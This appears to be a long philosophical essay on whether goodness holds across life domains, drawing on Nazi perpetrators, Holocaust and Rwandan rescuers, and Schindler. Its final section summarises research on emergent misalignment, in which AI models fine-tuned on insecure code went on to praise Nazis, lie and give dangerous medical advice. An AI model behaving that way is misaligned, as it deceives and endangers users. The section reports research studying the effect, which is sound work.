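People's moral behaviour normally differs a fair amount between settings, but the separation is rarely complete. How someone behaves in one setting is weak evidence of how they will behave in another, and a long record is much better evidence than a single act. Nobody seems to have observed the same adults many times both at home and at work, so we cannot yet tell how much of the inconsistency comes from a lasting division between spheres and how much from people having better and worse days.

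Even this rough answer makes the kindness of some perpetrators less puzzling. If being a good father only weakly predicts how a man will behave at work, any organisation that drafts 500 men will draft many good fathers, and they need not have split personalities to do its work. Their kindness at home is then roughly what we should expect of ordinary men, though their killing still needs explaining.

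These studies dealt with copied answers, coin tosses and affairs, so their comparison with mass killing is limited. A banker who lies about one losing toss in six can easily go on thinking of himself as honest. It is much harder for someone to go on thinking of himself as decent after taking part in the massacre at Józefów, and no experiment has measured whether the same habits make both possible.

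## Can a person be truly good in one sphere only?

A mass murderer may have been a gentle father, but his gentleness may not have been a virtue. For philosophers who follow Aristotle, virtue requires more than frequent good behaviour. On their view, a kind person has a settled disposition to feel, choose and act as the occasion requires, and for the right reasons.

A hard case for them is a man who is patient and generous with his own children and sends other children to their deaths. Stangl and Wirths both came close to this. Let us call him the commandant and assume he really is as good a father as his family believes, though the evidence about Stangl does not quite establish that.

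### Why no virtue would come alone

Aristotle held that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. Philosophers call this thesis the unity of virtue, and the classical argument for it has five steps.

1. A virtue reliably leads a person to act rightly, in unfamiliar circumstances as well as familiar ones.
2. Acting rightly that reliably takes practical wisdom, the good judgment that tells a person what each situation requires.
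3. Any situation may call for justice, courage, honesty and kindness at once, so practical wisdom must weigh every kind of consideration.
4. A person can weigh them all properly only if he cares about each as he should, which means having the virtue that goes with it.
5. Therefore nobody fully has one virtue without having the others.

*What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?* (Bailey, 2010) sets out John McDowell's well-known modern version of the argument. He argued that a person who is insensitive to justice will sometimes miss what kindness requires. For example, a teacher who raises a favourite pupil's mark to spare her feelings is unfair to the rest of the class and also misjudges what kindness requires. Practical wisdom therefore involves both finding the right response for each virtue and fitting these responses together, as *The Virtues (and a Few Vices) of Daniel Russell's Practical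 Intelligence* (Toner, 2011) describes.

The argument does not require anyone to display every virtue all the time. Bailey's example is a commander who is brave in a battle where nothing calls for generosity. If he would not have known how to act bravely in a situation that also called for generosity, he lacks the virtue of courage, even if he is lucky enough never to face one.

The commandant's tenderness at home was therefore not a virtue. He could not weigh what he owed to other people's children, and this distorted even his love for his own. Stangl gave his family's safety as a reason for staying at his post. Someone with practical wisdom would have seen that their safety did not justify taking part in mass murder. At best the commandant had what Aristotle called natural virtue, a good inclination without the judgment to guide it.

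Critics usually attack the first step. *Disunity of Virtue* (Sreenivasan, 2009) questions the premise that true virtue never leads a person astray. Some philosophers also find it natural to call a Nazi brave, even when his bravery makes him a more effective Nazi. Linda Zagzebski compares him to a cellist who has begun to learn the proper technique and sounds worse at first, but will end up playing better than someone who sticks to the old method. Similarly, the brave Nazi would be more virtuous than a well-meaning coward if someone could turn his bravery to a good cause. Bailey replies that a trait that might do good under better direction is not yet a virtue, though she admits that neither side has a conclusive argument.

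The commandant's tenderness is harder to dismiss than the Nazi's bravery because his patience already benefited his daughters, without first having to be redirected toward a good end. But Lifton thought family affection also helped the Auschwitz doctors keep killing. If he was right, the two cases are more alike than they seem.

Rosalind Hursthouse defends the unity of virtue by noting that we are surprised and puzzled to read that a man who saved a stranger from a burning building is also a rapist. She argues that we would not be surprised if we thought of courage and decency as separate traits. The blog post *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* (2021) replies that our surprise requires only that the traits be correlated. We would be surprised if a man lost at arm wrestling to a friend who can lift half as much, but we would not conclude that strength is a single thing. This seems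 right. Psychologists have found only weak correlations between moral behaviour in different settings, so even our surprise may be excessive.

The thesis also sets a very high standard for people we admire. Bailey mentions that Gandhi seems to have controlled his sons' lives too much, and it would be odd to conclude from this that he lacked fortitude. Gary Watson proposed a weaker version, in which a generous person must understand justice and kindness where they bear on generosity, but may sometimes get them wrong elsewhere. This would help Gandhi's case more than the commandant's, because the commandant failed in kindness itself when frightened children got off the trains at Treblinka and plainly needed it.

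### Badhwar's limited unity

The philosopher Neera Badhwar thinks it is a mistake to assume that virtues must be global. In a 1996 article, quoted in *What's up with the unity of the virtues?*, she replaced Aristotle's thesis with three claims about domains, her word for spheres.

A person who has a virtue in one domain need not have it, or any other virtue, in a different domain. A woman may be kind to her friends and colleagues but not to strangers. However, virtue in one domain rules out vice and ignorance in most others. If she is kind and just to her friends, she cannot be vicious towards everyone else, or ignorant of the basics of what is good for them. Within a single domain, each virtue requires the others, so if she is kind to her friends, she must also be just, generous and brave where they are concerned.

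Badhwar (2013), in *Moral Character*, writes that global virtue is logically possible but "asks too much of finite human beings", because it would take a deep understanding of other people, oneself and human institutions, and well-trained emotions in every part of life. She adds in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* that even someone who behaves admirably in all her everyday relationships is bound to hold some false theory about government, markets or drugs, and would act badly on it as a voter or juror. Badhwar notes that Aristotle came close to admitting that virtue has domains when he wrote that some men who are cowards in war face the loss of money with confidence.

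Human limits can explain why a father does little for other people's children, but not why he has those children killed, since he doesn't need broad understanding to see that this is bad for them. Badhwar's second claim allows for this difference, because it holds that a good friend can lack kindness towards strangers but cannot be vicious towards them.

The word "most" is a problem because the commandant is vicious only in his work and may be a considerate husband and a helpful neighbour, so he passes if we simply count domains. Badhwar compares a person's character to a skein of wool, which is still "pretty red" if most of the strands are red and some are black. The comparison suits a woman who is kind in most parts of her life and unkind in a few, but if we only count strands, the commandant is pretty red too.

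Badhwar can answer that some strands matter more than others. She says that nobody who has murdered for an inheritance, even once, is just or mostly just. That would show that the commandant is not a just man, but less clearly that he is not a kind father. By her third claim, kindness at home needs only justice at home. To deny that his tenderness was a virtue, she would have to say that one vice can be serious enough to rule out virtue in every other domain. This is plausible, but it moves her view some way back towards Aristotle's.

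Timing creates another difficulty. Following Aristotle, Badhwar thinks that a virtuous man can become vicious if he stays in a corrupting situation long enough. For example, a ruler with unchecked power, surrounded by flatterers, comes to believe that his tyranny is justified. Suppose that the commandant was a truly kind father before the war and became vicious during his first months at the camp. His kindness at home would then have stopped being a virtue during those months, although his daughters would not have noticed any change.

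That is less absurd than it sounds. If he had been kind because he cared about what children need, and the killing destroyed that concern, only affection and habit were left. But if the concern survived and he kept it out of his work, Badhwar still has to explain why his conduct at work should change the value of his conduct elsewhere.

### Full unity and the reply that virtue is an ideal

Defenders of full unity think Badhwar gives up too much. They argue that a person needs to be good enough in every domain of life but need not be perfect in any. A woman may be better with her pupils than with her brothers and still be kind to both. Badhwar accepts that a virtue can survive occasional lapses within a domain, so she needs a further reason to deny that someone could be good enough in every domain.

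The next argument is about people who are merely decent in some part of life. Such a person does the right thing by effort, against his inclinations, and often fails to notice what others need because he does not readily feel for them. A man who has to force himself to be kind may tell a grieving friend a painful truth at the wrong moment, and his weakness in kindness then spoils his honesty as well.

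Some concerns also aren't specific to one domain. Badhwar accepts that nobody can have any virtue without wanting to lead a good life and be a good person. It is hard to see how anyone could confine this wish to one part of his life. A man who exempts his work from it wants something narrower, such as to be a good father.

An old objection is that if each virtue requires all the others, nobody could acquire the first one. But people can improve in several virtues together before they have any of them fully, just as a student's grammar and vocabulary improve together long before she is fluent. Another objection is that the thesis seems to demand trivial virtues, such as wit. One reply is that only central virtues, such as justice and courage, have to come together. These replies make full unity a reasonable position, though they do not prove it.

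Other philosophers defend the unity of the virtues as an ideal that people approximate. Badhwar reports that Daniel Russell finds it highly implausible that actual people have all the virtues together, but thinks the virtues are united as "model concepts". On this view, a complete account of kindness would have to mention justice, even if no living person is both fully kind and fully just. Bailey thinks the ideal guards against complacency, and that we can still call people kind if they are very reliably, though not perfectly, kind.

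She adds that some virtues are more closely related than others. Kindness, generosity and compassion all depend on noticing how other people experience their situation, so practising one usually develops the others. Justice is less closely related to kindness, so a just man who is not kind should surprise us less than a kind man without compassion. The commandant is therefore a stranger case than Badhwar's example of a courageous judge who is an unkind mother, because his success at home depends on much the same abilities that he fails to use at work.

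If virtue is an ideal that people approach by degrees, the commandant has presumably come closer to it than a colleague who also beats his own children. That may be true, but he deserves little credit for it. It also seems wrong to describe him as partway to virtue when he spent most of his working life moving away from it.

Julia Annas, who also treats unified virtue as an ideal, objects to divided lives for a different reason. *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* quotes her description of a trial lawyer who is combative in court and cooperative at home. Annas thinks such a person lives with constant compromises and is open to painful conflict, whereas a virtuous person enjoys life partly because she is free of inner conflict. This may be true of many lawyers, but a man who divides his life successfully may feel very little conflict, so we can't judge his virtue by his peace of mind.

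### Local traits, partial virtues and mixed traits

John Doris thinks philosophers should stop expecting unity of this kind. He defends situationism, the view that situations explain moral behaviour better than global character traits do. In *Lack of Character* (2002) he wrote that, put crudely, "people typically lack character." He meant that most people's good behaviour depends too much on their circumstances for us to credit them with traits like honesty or compassion.

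Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, allows that people have "local" traits, which are steady over time but tied to particular situations. For example, someone may reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers after just finding a coin, and reliably walk past otherwise. He describes personality as a fragmented collection of many such traits, good and bad, so someone disposed to be honest in one situation is often disposed to be dishonest in another.

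On Doris's account, the commandant is not a paradox, because he has one disposition with his daughters and another at the camp. He also sees his daughters in the same house at the same times of day, so his steadiness with them may owe as much to the routine as to him. The account is useful in practice because it implies that we should never predict how a man will use power over strangers from how he behaves at home. But it only describes the division in the commandant's behavior, and doesn't explain why he treats his own children differently from everyone else's.

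Badhwar objects that a very local trait cannot be a virtue, because virtue requires understanding and understanding is general. We would not say that a man understood German if he could follow it only when his wife spoke it. This is a good reason not to call local traits virtues, but it does not refute Doris, who can reply that the traits people have are local, whatever we call them.

Some Aristotelians answer Doris that virtue is mainly a way of seeing what matters, which a person may keep even when the situation leads him to act badly. Doris replies that "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely" would not make an inspiring epitaph. Even on the Aristotelian view, the commandant would not count as virtuous if, like Stangl, he saw his victims as cargo.

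Robert Adams agrees with Doris that good traits are often narrow, but thinks they can still be virtues. Adams (2010), in *A theory of virtue*, defines virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good" and says that many actual people have moral virtues. According to Bradley's review of Adams's 2006 book, also called *A Theory of Virtue*, Adams holds that virtues come in separate modules and that strong situations can overcome them, but that they are still excellent. In *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (2015), he contrasts a brave soldier, who accepts dangers he could run away from, with a brave cancer patient, who copes with a danger she cannot escape. He sees no good reason to suppose that someone who can do one can also do the other.

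The commandant is more likely to count as virtuous on Adams's account than on any that follows Aristotle closely. His daughters' welfare is a real good, and he is steadily for it. Adams also thinks it is right to care far more about a few people than about everyone else, because someone who cared equally about everybody would not care enough about anyone. The commandant's preference for his own children is therefore not a fault in itself.

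But one must also be for the good thing in an excellent way, and Bradley complains that Adams offers no general principle for telling when someone is. Without one, Adams's definition does not settle the commandant's case. One person may admire his devotion to his daughters, while another finds nothing admirable in a love that leaves a man able to kill other children.

Bradley prefers Thomas Hurka's view that we should love things in proportion to how good they are. Hurka can fault the commandant for treating some children's lives as precious and others as worthless. Hurka's principle makes ordinary parental love harder to justify, though Bradley suggests that people with limited emotional resources do better to care properly for a few than inadequately for everyone. The commandant could hardly use this excuse, because leaving the other children alone did not require much love.

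Christian Miller takes a position between Doris and the Aristotelians. In *Moral Character* (2013) he argues that most people have neither virtues nor vices but "mixed traits", which combine good tendencies with bad ones. Unlike Doris's local traits, mixed traits operate in many kinds of situation. A person with a mixed trait for helping may be more willing to help when she feels guilty or cheerful, and less willing when she fears embarrassing herself.

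Miller's idea could explain the commandant's division, because a single disposition might produce his behaviour in both places. He might want to please whoever is around him, as the more agreeable contestants on the French game show perhaps did. If so, his tenderness is not a virtue even at home, because it depends too much on what other people want from him.

But it might be unfair to deny that someone is kind just because something else makes kindness easier. Badhwar makes this point against Miller's claim that kindness prompted by a good mood is a mere "causal byproduct". The mood may just help a person act on a concern she already has. However we judge the commandant's evenings, "mixed" seems too mild a word for him after a year of running a death camp.

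### Does he love children, or only his own?

This question is partly factual, because several very different men could fit the description of the commandant. One might be moved by any child's distress and have to suppress that feeling at work. The clerk at Łuków who asked to be excused from shooting had this feeling and acted on it. If the commandant has it too, he should show signs of suppressing it, such as staying away from the transports or drinking in the evenings. Stangl showed some of these signs, although by his own account the children at Treblinka did not remind him of his own.

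Another commandant might love two particular girls and have no interest in any other children. We could find out by watching him with his neighbours' children. Or he might be fond of any German child and indifferent to Jewish ones, as Himmler's idea of decency allowed. His kindness would then extend beyond his home to millions of strangers, but not to a Jewish child in front of him.

Mengele, who befriended Roma children and then helped to kill them, fits none of these descriptions. He liked children in the sense that he enjoyed their company, but he did not care enough about what happened to them. Being good with children is therefore poor evidence that a man loves them.

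The commandant's love for his own children may also have been conditional. Stangl had worked in the "euthanasia" programme. If one of his daughters had been disabled, he might have done anything to protect her, or he might have come to see her as the programme taught him to see others. In the second case, his love would have been conditional even at home, although in a healthy family this would never have shown. Nobody can now find out which he would have done. Bailey's commander raises the same difficulty, since passing the tests that happen to arise does not prove that someone would have passed others.

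Suppose the commandant's love was unconditional but confined to his daughters. That alone is not a defect, since no good father loves his daughter merely as an example of a child, and most parents would save their own child from a fire before a stranger's. But his understanding counts against him. To be a good father, he must have known that hunger and fear are terrible for a small girl, and that she needs her mother. This was true of his daughters because they were children, not because they were his, so he already knew everything he needed to know about the children on the trains.

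He therefore loved his own children but not children in general, unless, like the clerk, he also felt for the others. If he did, he had more real kindness than a man who felt nothing. He was also more clearly to blame, because he felt the reason to stop and carried on.

### What to call a virtue

Some of these philosophers' disagreements are about facts. Badhwar says that global virtue is psychologically impossible. One person who had it would prove her wrong, so it makes sense to look closely at people who risked their lives to hide strangers. Defenders of full unity say that weakness in one virtue spoils the others, which researchers could test by following the same people through different parts of their lives. Doris and Miller disagree about whether a person's behavior comes from one broad disposition or many narrow ones.

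But suppose we knew everything about the commandant, including how he would have treated a disabled daughter or a neighbour's son. Doris, Adams, Badhwar and a defender of full unity could then agree on every prediction about him and still disagree about what the word "virtue" is for, and therefore about whether his tenderness was one.

That need not make the argument trivial, because people use the word for different purposes. Adams, who is interested in moral education, points out that lying, stealing and cheating in a test are wrong for rather different reasons, so a child may learn more from thinking about each of them than from a general lesson about honesty. Names for narrow virtues are useful for this purpose, but much less useful for deciding whom to trust with power over strangers. Calling the commandant kind does no harm if we mean only that he was good to his daughters, but we are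 badly wrong if we mean that other people's children would be safe with him.

On balance, it seems better not to call the commandant's tenderness the virtue of kindness, because he was unkind to other children whose needs he understood perfectly well. That was a failure of kindness itself, not of temperance, courage or some other virtue that a kind person might conceivably lack. This reason is narrower than Aristotle's, and it still allows that Gandhi had fortitude although he was a controlling father, or that a generous woman may be a coward. The commandant's case is therefore a good reason to deny that a man can be truly kind only to his own children, but it gives hardly any support to the claim that nobody can have one virtue without having them all.

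## Do refusers and rescuers show goodness that held everywhere?

If anyone has been good in every part of life, we would expect to find them among those who risked death to save strangers from mass murder. In occupied Poland, helping a Jew was punishable by death, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rescuers, Holocaust*. But people can also behave well for reasons specific to their situation. Lieutenant Buchmann of Reserve Police Battalion 101 explained his refusal to kill partly by the business he had to go back to, and we know hardly anything about how he treated people in the rest of his life.

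### What set the rescuers apart

Samuel and Pearl Oliner's *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) compared people who had helped Jews during the Holocaust with people who had stood by. Samuel, a sociologist and Holocaust survivor, interviewed more than 700 rescuers and non-rescuers, according to the publisher of the 1992 edition. The couple kept collecting cases, and Beliefnet's *Research Indicates Real Heroes Come From Loving Families* (2001) gives later totals of 800 rescuers and 250 bystanders.

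The Oliners found that rescuers had more empathy and a stronger sense of connection to other people than non-rescuers did. They attributed this to a disposition they called "extensivity", the tendency to form committed attachments and to accept obligations towards many different kinds of people. Stangl was attached to his family but felt no obligation to the people on the trains. Extensivity sounds like a global trait, because someone who has it should care about a neighbour, an employee and a fugitive.

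Rescuers also seem to have grown up differently. The psychologist Elizabeth Midlarsky compared the families of 98 rescuers with those of neighbours who had not helped. Beliefnet reports that the rescuers came from more affectionate families, which did more together and talked more. Every rescuer remembered a role model, usually a helpful person without prejudice, while the neighbours rarely did.

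Campbell (2010), in *Contradictory Behavior During Genocides*, notes that rescuers in the Oliners' study were also more likely than non-rescuers to have lived among Jews, worked with them or had Jewish friends before the war. People who ended up helping strangers had often begun by helping someone they knew.

The interviews took place decades after the war, which makes the findings on upbringing and personality hard to interpret. By then, rescuers and people who had refused to help had had a long time to decide what kind of people they were, and this may have affected how they remembered their parents. Rescuing someone may also have changed the rescuer's personality. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self*, citing the Oliners, connects helping with a strong belief in one's own ability to influence events, but someone who kept a family alive in the attic for two years might well have acquired that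 belief by doing so.

Another problem is how researchers select rescuers to study. Campbell points out that they have usually looked for the most heroic cases, people who saved many Jews over a long period, and have treated rescuers as a separate category from killers and bystanders. This leaves out anyone who hid one Jew and betrayed another. If a study selects people for exemplary behaviour, we cannot use it to estimate how often people who do good also do harm.

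The Oliners' evidence is also mostly about how widely a person's concern extends across groups. To learn whether the rescuers were good in every part of their lives, we would also need to know how they treated their wives, children and employees, preferably from those people themselves.

### Who was asked?

Varese and Yaish (2000), in *The Importance of Being Asked*, reanalysed data from the Oliners' institute and found that a direct request for help substantially increased the chance of a rescue. If the main difference between rescuers and bystanders was that rescuers had been asked for help, character would seem to matter much less than the Oliners thought.

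An earlier version of the research, Varese and Yaish's working paper *Altruism*, describes two problems faced by someone willing to help. He might not know how to rescue anyone, or whether to trust the person who wanted help. A mistake could be very dangerous, for example if the supposed fugitive was an informer. Being asked for help solved the first problem. The second was easier if he already knew the person, or if someone he trusted had sent them.

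However, Varese and Yaish also found that few of the people asked failed to help. They took this to suggest that Jews chose carefully whom to ask, and that rescuers had somehow shown beforehand that they were willing.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 adults in a town would hide a fugitive if asked. If fugitives ask 50 people at random, about five will agree. If they judge their neighbours well and choose whom to ask, perhaps 45 will. In the second case, nine out of ten adults in the town would still refuse if asked, but being asked would look almost decisive, because 90 percent of those asked become rescuers and nobody else does.

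Whether willing people get to act depends on being asked, but character may still determine who is willing. In the same example, 55 willing people never hear from a fugitive. An interviewer would later count them as bystanders, although they differ from the rescuers only in luck. This would make rescuers and bystanders look more alike in character than willing and unwilling people are. It could also make friendship with Jews look more important as a motive than it was, since people with Jewish friends were more likely to be asked.

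How fugitives chose whom to ask for help is some evidence that moral behaviour is consistent. They had to predict from someone's ordinary conduct, or from a go-between's opinion of it, how that person would behave in great danger. If few of the people they asked refused, those predictions must have been fairly good.

But this depends on hearing about the failures. Campbell tells of a Polish farmer who was hiding eight-year-old Dana Szapira and her mother in his cowshed. A Jewish man living in the woods came and asked him to find a doctor for his teenage son, who had gangrene. The farmer reported the father and son to the Gestapo, the German secret police, who shot them both, and he received two kilograms of sugar. A man like this is unlikely to tell an interviewer about the second request, and the people who made it are dead. The true rate of refusal must therefore have been higher than any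 survey of survivors, rescuers and bystanders could show.

Requests can also lead people to kill. In Rwanda in 1994, leaders and groups of killers often recruited men face to face, at their homes or on the road. According to LSE's *Social networks and close quarters*, the political scientist Omar McDoom found that killers had much bigger social networks than other people. A man with many friends may be more likely to be asked to hide someone, but he is also more likely to be asked to join an attack.

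### Rwandans who killed and rescued

On 6 April 1994 an unknown attacker shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, a member of the Hutu majority. Over the next hundred days Hutu extremists and the many civilians they recruited killed about 800,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The two groups spoke the same language, mostly shared the same religion and often married each other.

In *Killing Neighbors*, the political scientist Lee Ann Fujii draws on her interviews with 82 people from two rural communities, conducted ten years after the Rwandan genocide, when 28 of them were in prison. She sought out people who had behaved in different ways, from killing to rescuing, and found some who had done both. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, the sociologist Luft (2015) uses 31 interviews, some of them Fujii's and the rest from two other collections, to explain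 why the same person might kill on one day and save someone on another.

Fujii describes a member of one of the killing groups, whom she calls Olivier, as "every bit the willing executioner". One day, when he was alone, he met a Tutsi boy from his neighbourhood who was trying to escape, and showed him a safe way out. He explained that it was hard to save anyone when you were in a big group, because the others would tell you to kill the person yourself. Fujii concluded more generally that "groups kill; individuals do not" in a talk reported in Scoop's *Rwanda*.

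Olivier was able to help the boy because he was alone, but that does not explain why he did. He could have walked past, or fetched the others. Some concern for a neighbour's child had evidently survived his time with the group, though it was too weak to make him take a risk. We cannot say whether this was kindness or a passing mood without knowing how he behaved at other times when nobody was watching.

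Jean-Baptiste faced much greater pressure. He was a Hutu, and his wife, Spéciose Mukandahunga, was Tutsi. The killers told him that to save her life, he had to cut down a Tutsi man in front of them and prove he was no "cheater", their word for someone who avoided killing. Somebody pushed him forward from behind with both elbows. He struck the man with a machete, saw the blood and jumped back. He recalled that killing was compulsory at first, but that he and the others got used to it and "became naturally cruel". They no longer needed orders or the threat of a fine.

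This man may have invented the shove and the threat to excuse himself. His admission that he later killed without encouragement is more credible, because he gains nothing by it. The first killing is weak evidence about his character, since many decent men might kill a stranger to save their wives, but the later killings are stronger evidence. His story also suggests that he did not keep his home life separate from the killing, because he started killing for his wife's sake. As Waller's theory predicts, his attitude seems to have changed as he kept killing.

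Another man asked a local official to spare his Tutsi parents-in-law. The official set conditions, then put him at the front of an attack on other Tutsi. In cases like these, the rescue and the murder were parts of the same bargain, so the rescue does not prove that the killing left a good side of the person untouched.

Michel's case involves no such bargain. He and his siblings hid four Tutsi neighbours in their homes, but he also helped to kill a Tutsi man who had stopped at his house to ask for directions. Campbell thinks social distance explains this kind of behaviour, because people rescue those close to them and kill those who are not. He argues that it makes no sense to look for murderous or altruistic people, since the same person can be either, depending on the victim.

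This fits Michel well, but Luft objects that many Rwandans killed neighbours and even relatives. In a survey of 210 perpetrators by the political scientist Scott Straus, nearly 70 percent had a Tutsi family member. Campbell also counts very slight ties as closeness. In the Lublin ghetto, a German guard known as a murderer led a young Jewish woman and her husband out at gunpoint, past the Ukrainian guards at the gate. He told her she was "too beautiful to die". Their only tie was that he had paid her a lot of attention before. If that counts as closeness, almost any rescue would fit the theory.

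People who save only strangers are harder for Campbell to explain. Fox and Nyseth Brehm, in *Resisting Genocidal Violence*, interviewed 160 Rwandan rescuers who had taken part in almost two thousand rescues. Most had first saved someone they knew, such as a neighbour or a distant relative, but a third had saved only strangers. Social closeness cannot explain why this third acted, so character or belief may have mattered more. Many said they were doing right by God and expected a reward in the afterlife if they died.

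Habits formed for other reasons also helped some of these rescuers. Fox and Nyseth Brehm found that religious practices such as not drinking helped shield people from recruitment into the killing. A habit from one part of life can therefore keep a person from doing wrong in another, even if that person has no concern for the victims.

Money also helped some men avoid killing. Those who stayed out often had to pay a fine of about 2,000 Rwandan francs, and a wealthy man named Fréderic gave a local organiser 7,000 francs to leave him alone. Luft argues that poorer men sometimes killed because they could not afford to pay. Someone who paid may therefore have had no stronger conscience than a poor neighbour who joined in.

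Whether people joined the killing also depended on where they lived. The southern region of Butare stayed peaceful for two weeks after the president's death. Then extremists took control, killed the head of the local government, who had tried to prevent violence, and began attacking anyone who refused to take part. Many who had refused at first now joined the killing. In Giti, where the mayor opposed the violence and rebel forces arrived quickly, there were no mass killings and most Tutsi survived. It is hard to believe that better character explains the difference, since most people in Giti never faced the same pressure.

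### Oskar Schindler

Oskar Schindler is the best-known rescuer whose private life was far from admirable. He was a German businessman from Moravia who had spied for German military intelligence and joined the Nazi party before the war. He took over an enamelware factory in Kraków and employed Jews because they were cheaper than Poles. He drank heavily, dealt on the black market and was repeatedly unfaithful to his wife, Emilie.

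He also spent a fortune on bribes and food to keep his workers alive. In the autumn of 1944, when the SS was closing the camps around Kraków, he arranged to move more than a thousand workers to a new factory in Moravia. Emilie Schindler helped feed and nurse the prisoners there. After the war the couple emigrated to Argentina, and in 1957 he went back to Germany without her. His later businesses failed, and he lived partly on money from people he had saved.

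Schindler, a bad husband who ran a refuge, looks like the reverse of Stangl, a devoted husband who ran a death camp. Much of the evidence for Stangl's goodness comes from his family, while much of the evidence for Schindler's comes from the people in his power. They had reason to be grateful to him, but their survival is a fact about his conduct that does not depend on anyone's opinion of him.

The comparison has limits, because infidelity is a far smaller wrong than mass murder. Schindler's case shows that someone can do great good without being faithful or considerate at home, but not that someone can be wicked in one part of life and good in another. Strict defenders of the unity of virtue would deny that he was fully kind. They may be right, but most of us would still rather have had him running the factory than a faithful husband who followed the rules.

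Some of Schindler's faults seem to have helped him rescue people. He enjoyed risk, lied easily and knew how to entertain corrupt officials. This made him an unreliable husband, but it also helped him deceive the SS, so in this respect he had the same personality in his marriage and in his rescue work. These traits do not explain why he used them to save people, since plenty of charming black marketeers in occupied Poland merely got rich.

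His motives may also have changed. He began by profiting from Jewish labour and ended by spending his money to protect the labourers. The change that Waller described in killers could happen in rescuers too. A man who has protected his workers from one roundup may begin to think of himself as their protector. If this happened to him, his goodness was partly a result of the rescue, and we should not expect to find all of it in his earlier life.

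### Goodness towards strangers and goodness at home

Global goodness has to cover different people, including strangers, and different spheres of life. The research on rescuers gives fairly good evidence that some people's concern extends to a wide range of people. The Rwandans who saved only strangers are the clearest example, and the Oliners' findings also support this. Schindler shows that a person's goodness can extend to many people without extending equally far across the spheres of his life.

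Neera Badhwar's claim that nobody is virtuous in every part of life has therefore not been refuted, mainly because hardly anybody has tested it on rescuers. Some rescuers may have been as good at home as they were to fugitives. Refusers are even harder to judge, because a man can refuse to kill out of disgust or fear of God, or because he can afford the fine.

Jennie Burnet, who has interviewed Rwandan rescuers, wants scholars to study acts instead of sorting people into fixed types. According to USC Shoah Foundation's *Jennie Burnet Lecture Summary*, her reason is that many people moved between killing, rescuing and standing by. This is a sensible way to study genocide, but to learn whether goodness extends to a whole life, researchers would also have to follow the same people from one act to the next.

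A better study would start with requests for help. Survivors often asked several people, and could name those who refused as well as those who agreed. Researchers could then compare people who had faced a similar request at a similar risk, ideally including siblings who had responded differently. They could search for records of their other conduct, such as divorces, wage disputes and criminal cases, as in the Ashley Madison study. Interviewers who did not know who had helped could also talk to these people's former employees and grown children.

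It is almost too late to interview people who faced these choices during the Holocaust, but many Rwandans who faced them are still alive. If those who sheltered people also turned out to be fairer employers and kinder parents than those who turned them away, that would be evidence of goodness across a whole life. If they turned out to be no better, Schindler would look much less like an exception.

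## Can training make an AI model behave well in one setting and badly in another?

Researchers have rarely observed the same people many times at home, at work and under pressure to do wrong. They can easily make this kind of comparison with an AI model, because they can decide what it learns, ask it the same question in many settings, and train several copies to see whether the result holds. Since 2025 they have used these methods to test whether bad conduct learned in one setting spreads to others.

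A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, from which it learns to imitate many kinds of speaker. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers they want it to give. Each example slightly changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The model uses the same numbers for everything it writes, so examples about one subject can change its answers about another. Fine-tuning also influences which persona, or consistent character, the model normally adopts in its answers. Developers aim for a helpful and honest assistant, but the model can still imitate other characters from its earlier training.

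Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour goes against human values or its developers' intentions. In most of the experiments below, a second language model judged which answers were misaligned.

### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Qureshi, who interviewed Owain Evans, one of the researchers, reports that one model from Evans's team invited Hitler's cabinet to a historical dinner party and another wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill Einstein in his crib. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad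 behaviour that appears after a model is trained on one narrow kind.

This looks like a unity of vice, the counterpart of Aristotle's unity of virtue, because a single bad habit seemed to bring many others. One explanation is that the model adopts a persona. In the writing a model learns from, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably dishonest in other ways too. If the model fits the new examples by adopting that sort of character, it will pick up the rest of the character's behaviour.

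A comparison in the original study supports this. Betley's team trained other models on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the tests. The code was identical, so the misalignment must have depended on the circumstances in which the assistant supplied it. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned either.

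A narrowly bad model also seems harder to produce than a broadly bad one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues measured how efficient and stable the narrow and general solutions were, and found general misalignment much easier to reach. Zhang's team then trained a model on risky financial advice several times, each time with a different schedule for the size of the training steps. They hoped that one run would learn the bad advice as well as the others but behave better on other subjects, but they found no meaningful difference.

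However, the spread may not all come from vice. Zhang's team also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. Any further training can erode the effects of earlier safety training, which may explain part of this result. It can't explain all of it, because the models trained on secure code remained well behaved.

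### Bad conduct fades with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad behaviour spreads from the training examples to similar prompts, and that it weakens as prompts become less similar. They dispute the idea that these models acquire an evil persona.

The researchers measured resemblance using the long list of numbers that a model turns each prompt into as it processes it. Before any harmful training, they recorded these numbers for the training prompts and for 822 questions that people had put to chatbots, then calculated how far each question lay from the average training prompt. After the training, another model scored the answers to these questions for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged -0.73, so answers were usually worse the closer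 a question lay to the training data. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

That figure overstates how predictable individual answers are. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to twenty, which removes much of the variation between single questions, just as averaging many tests did for the schoolchildren's honesty. For three of the four kinds of training data, the nearer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which left more room for an evil answer. But the pattern also appeared with the insecure code, where the nearer questions did not tend to be more open-ended.

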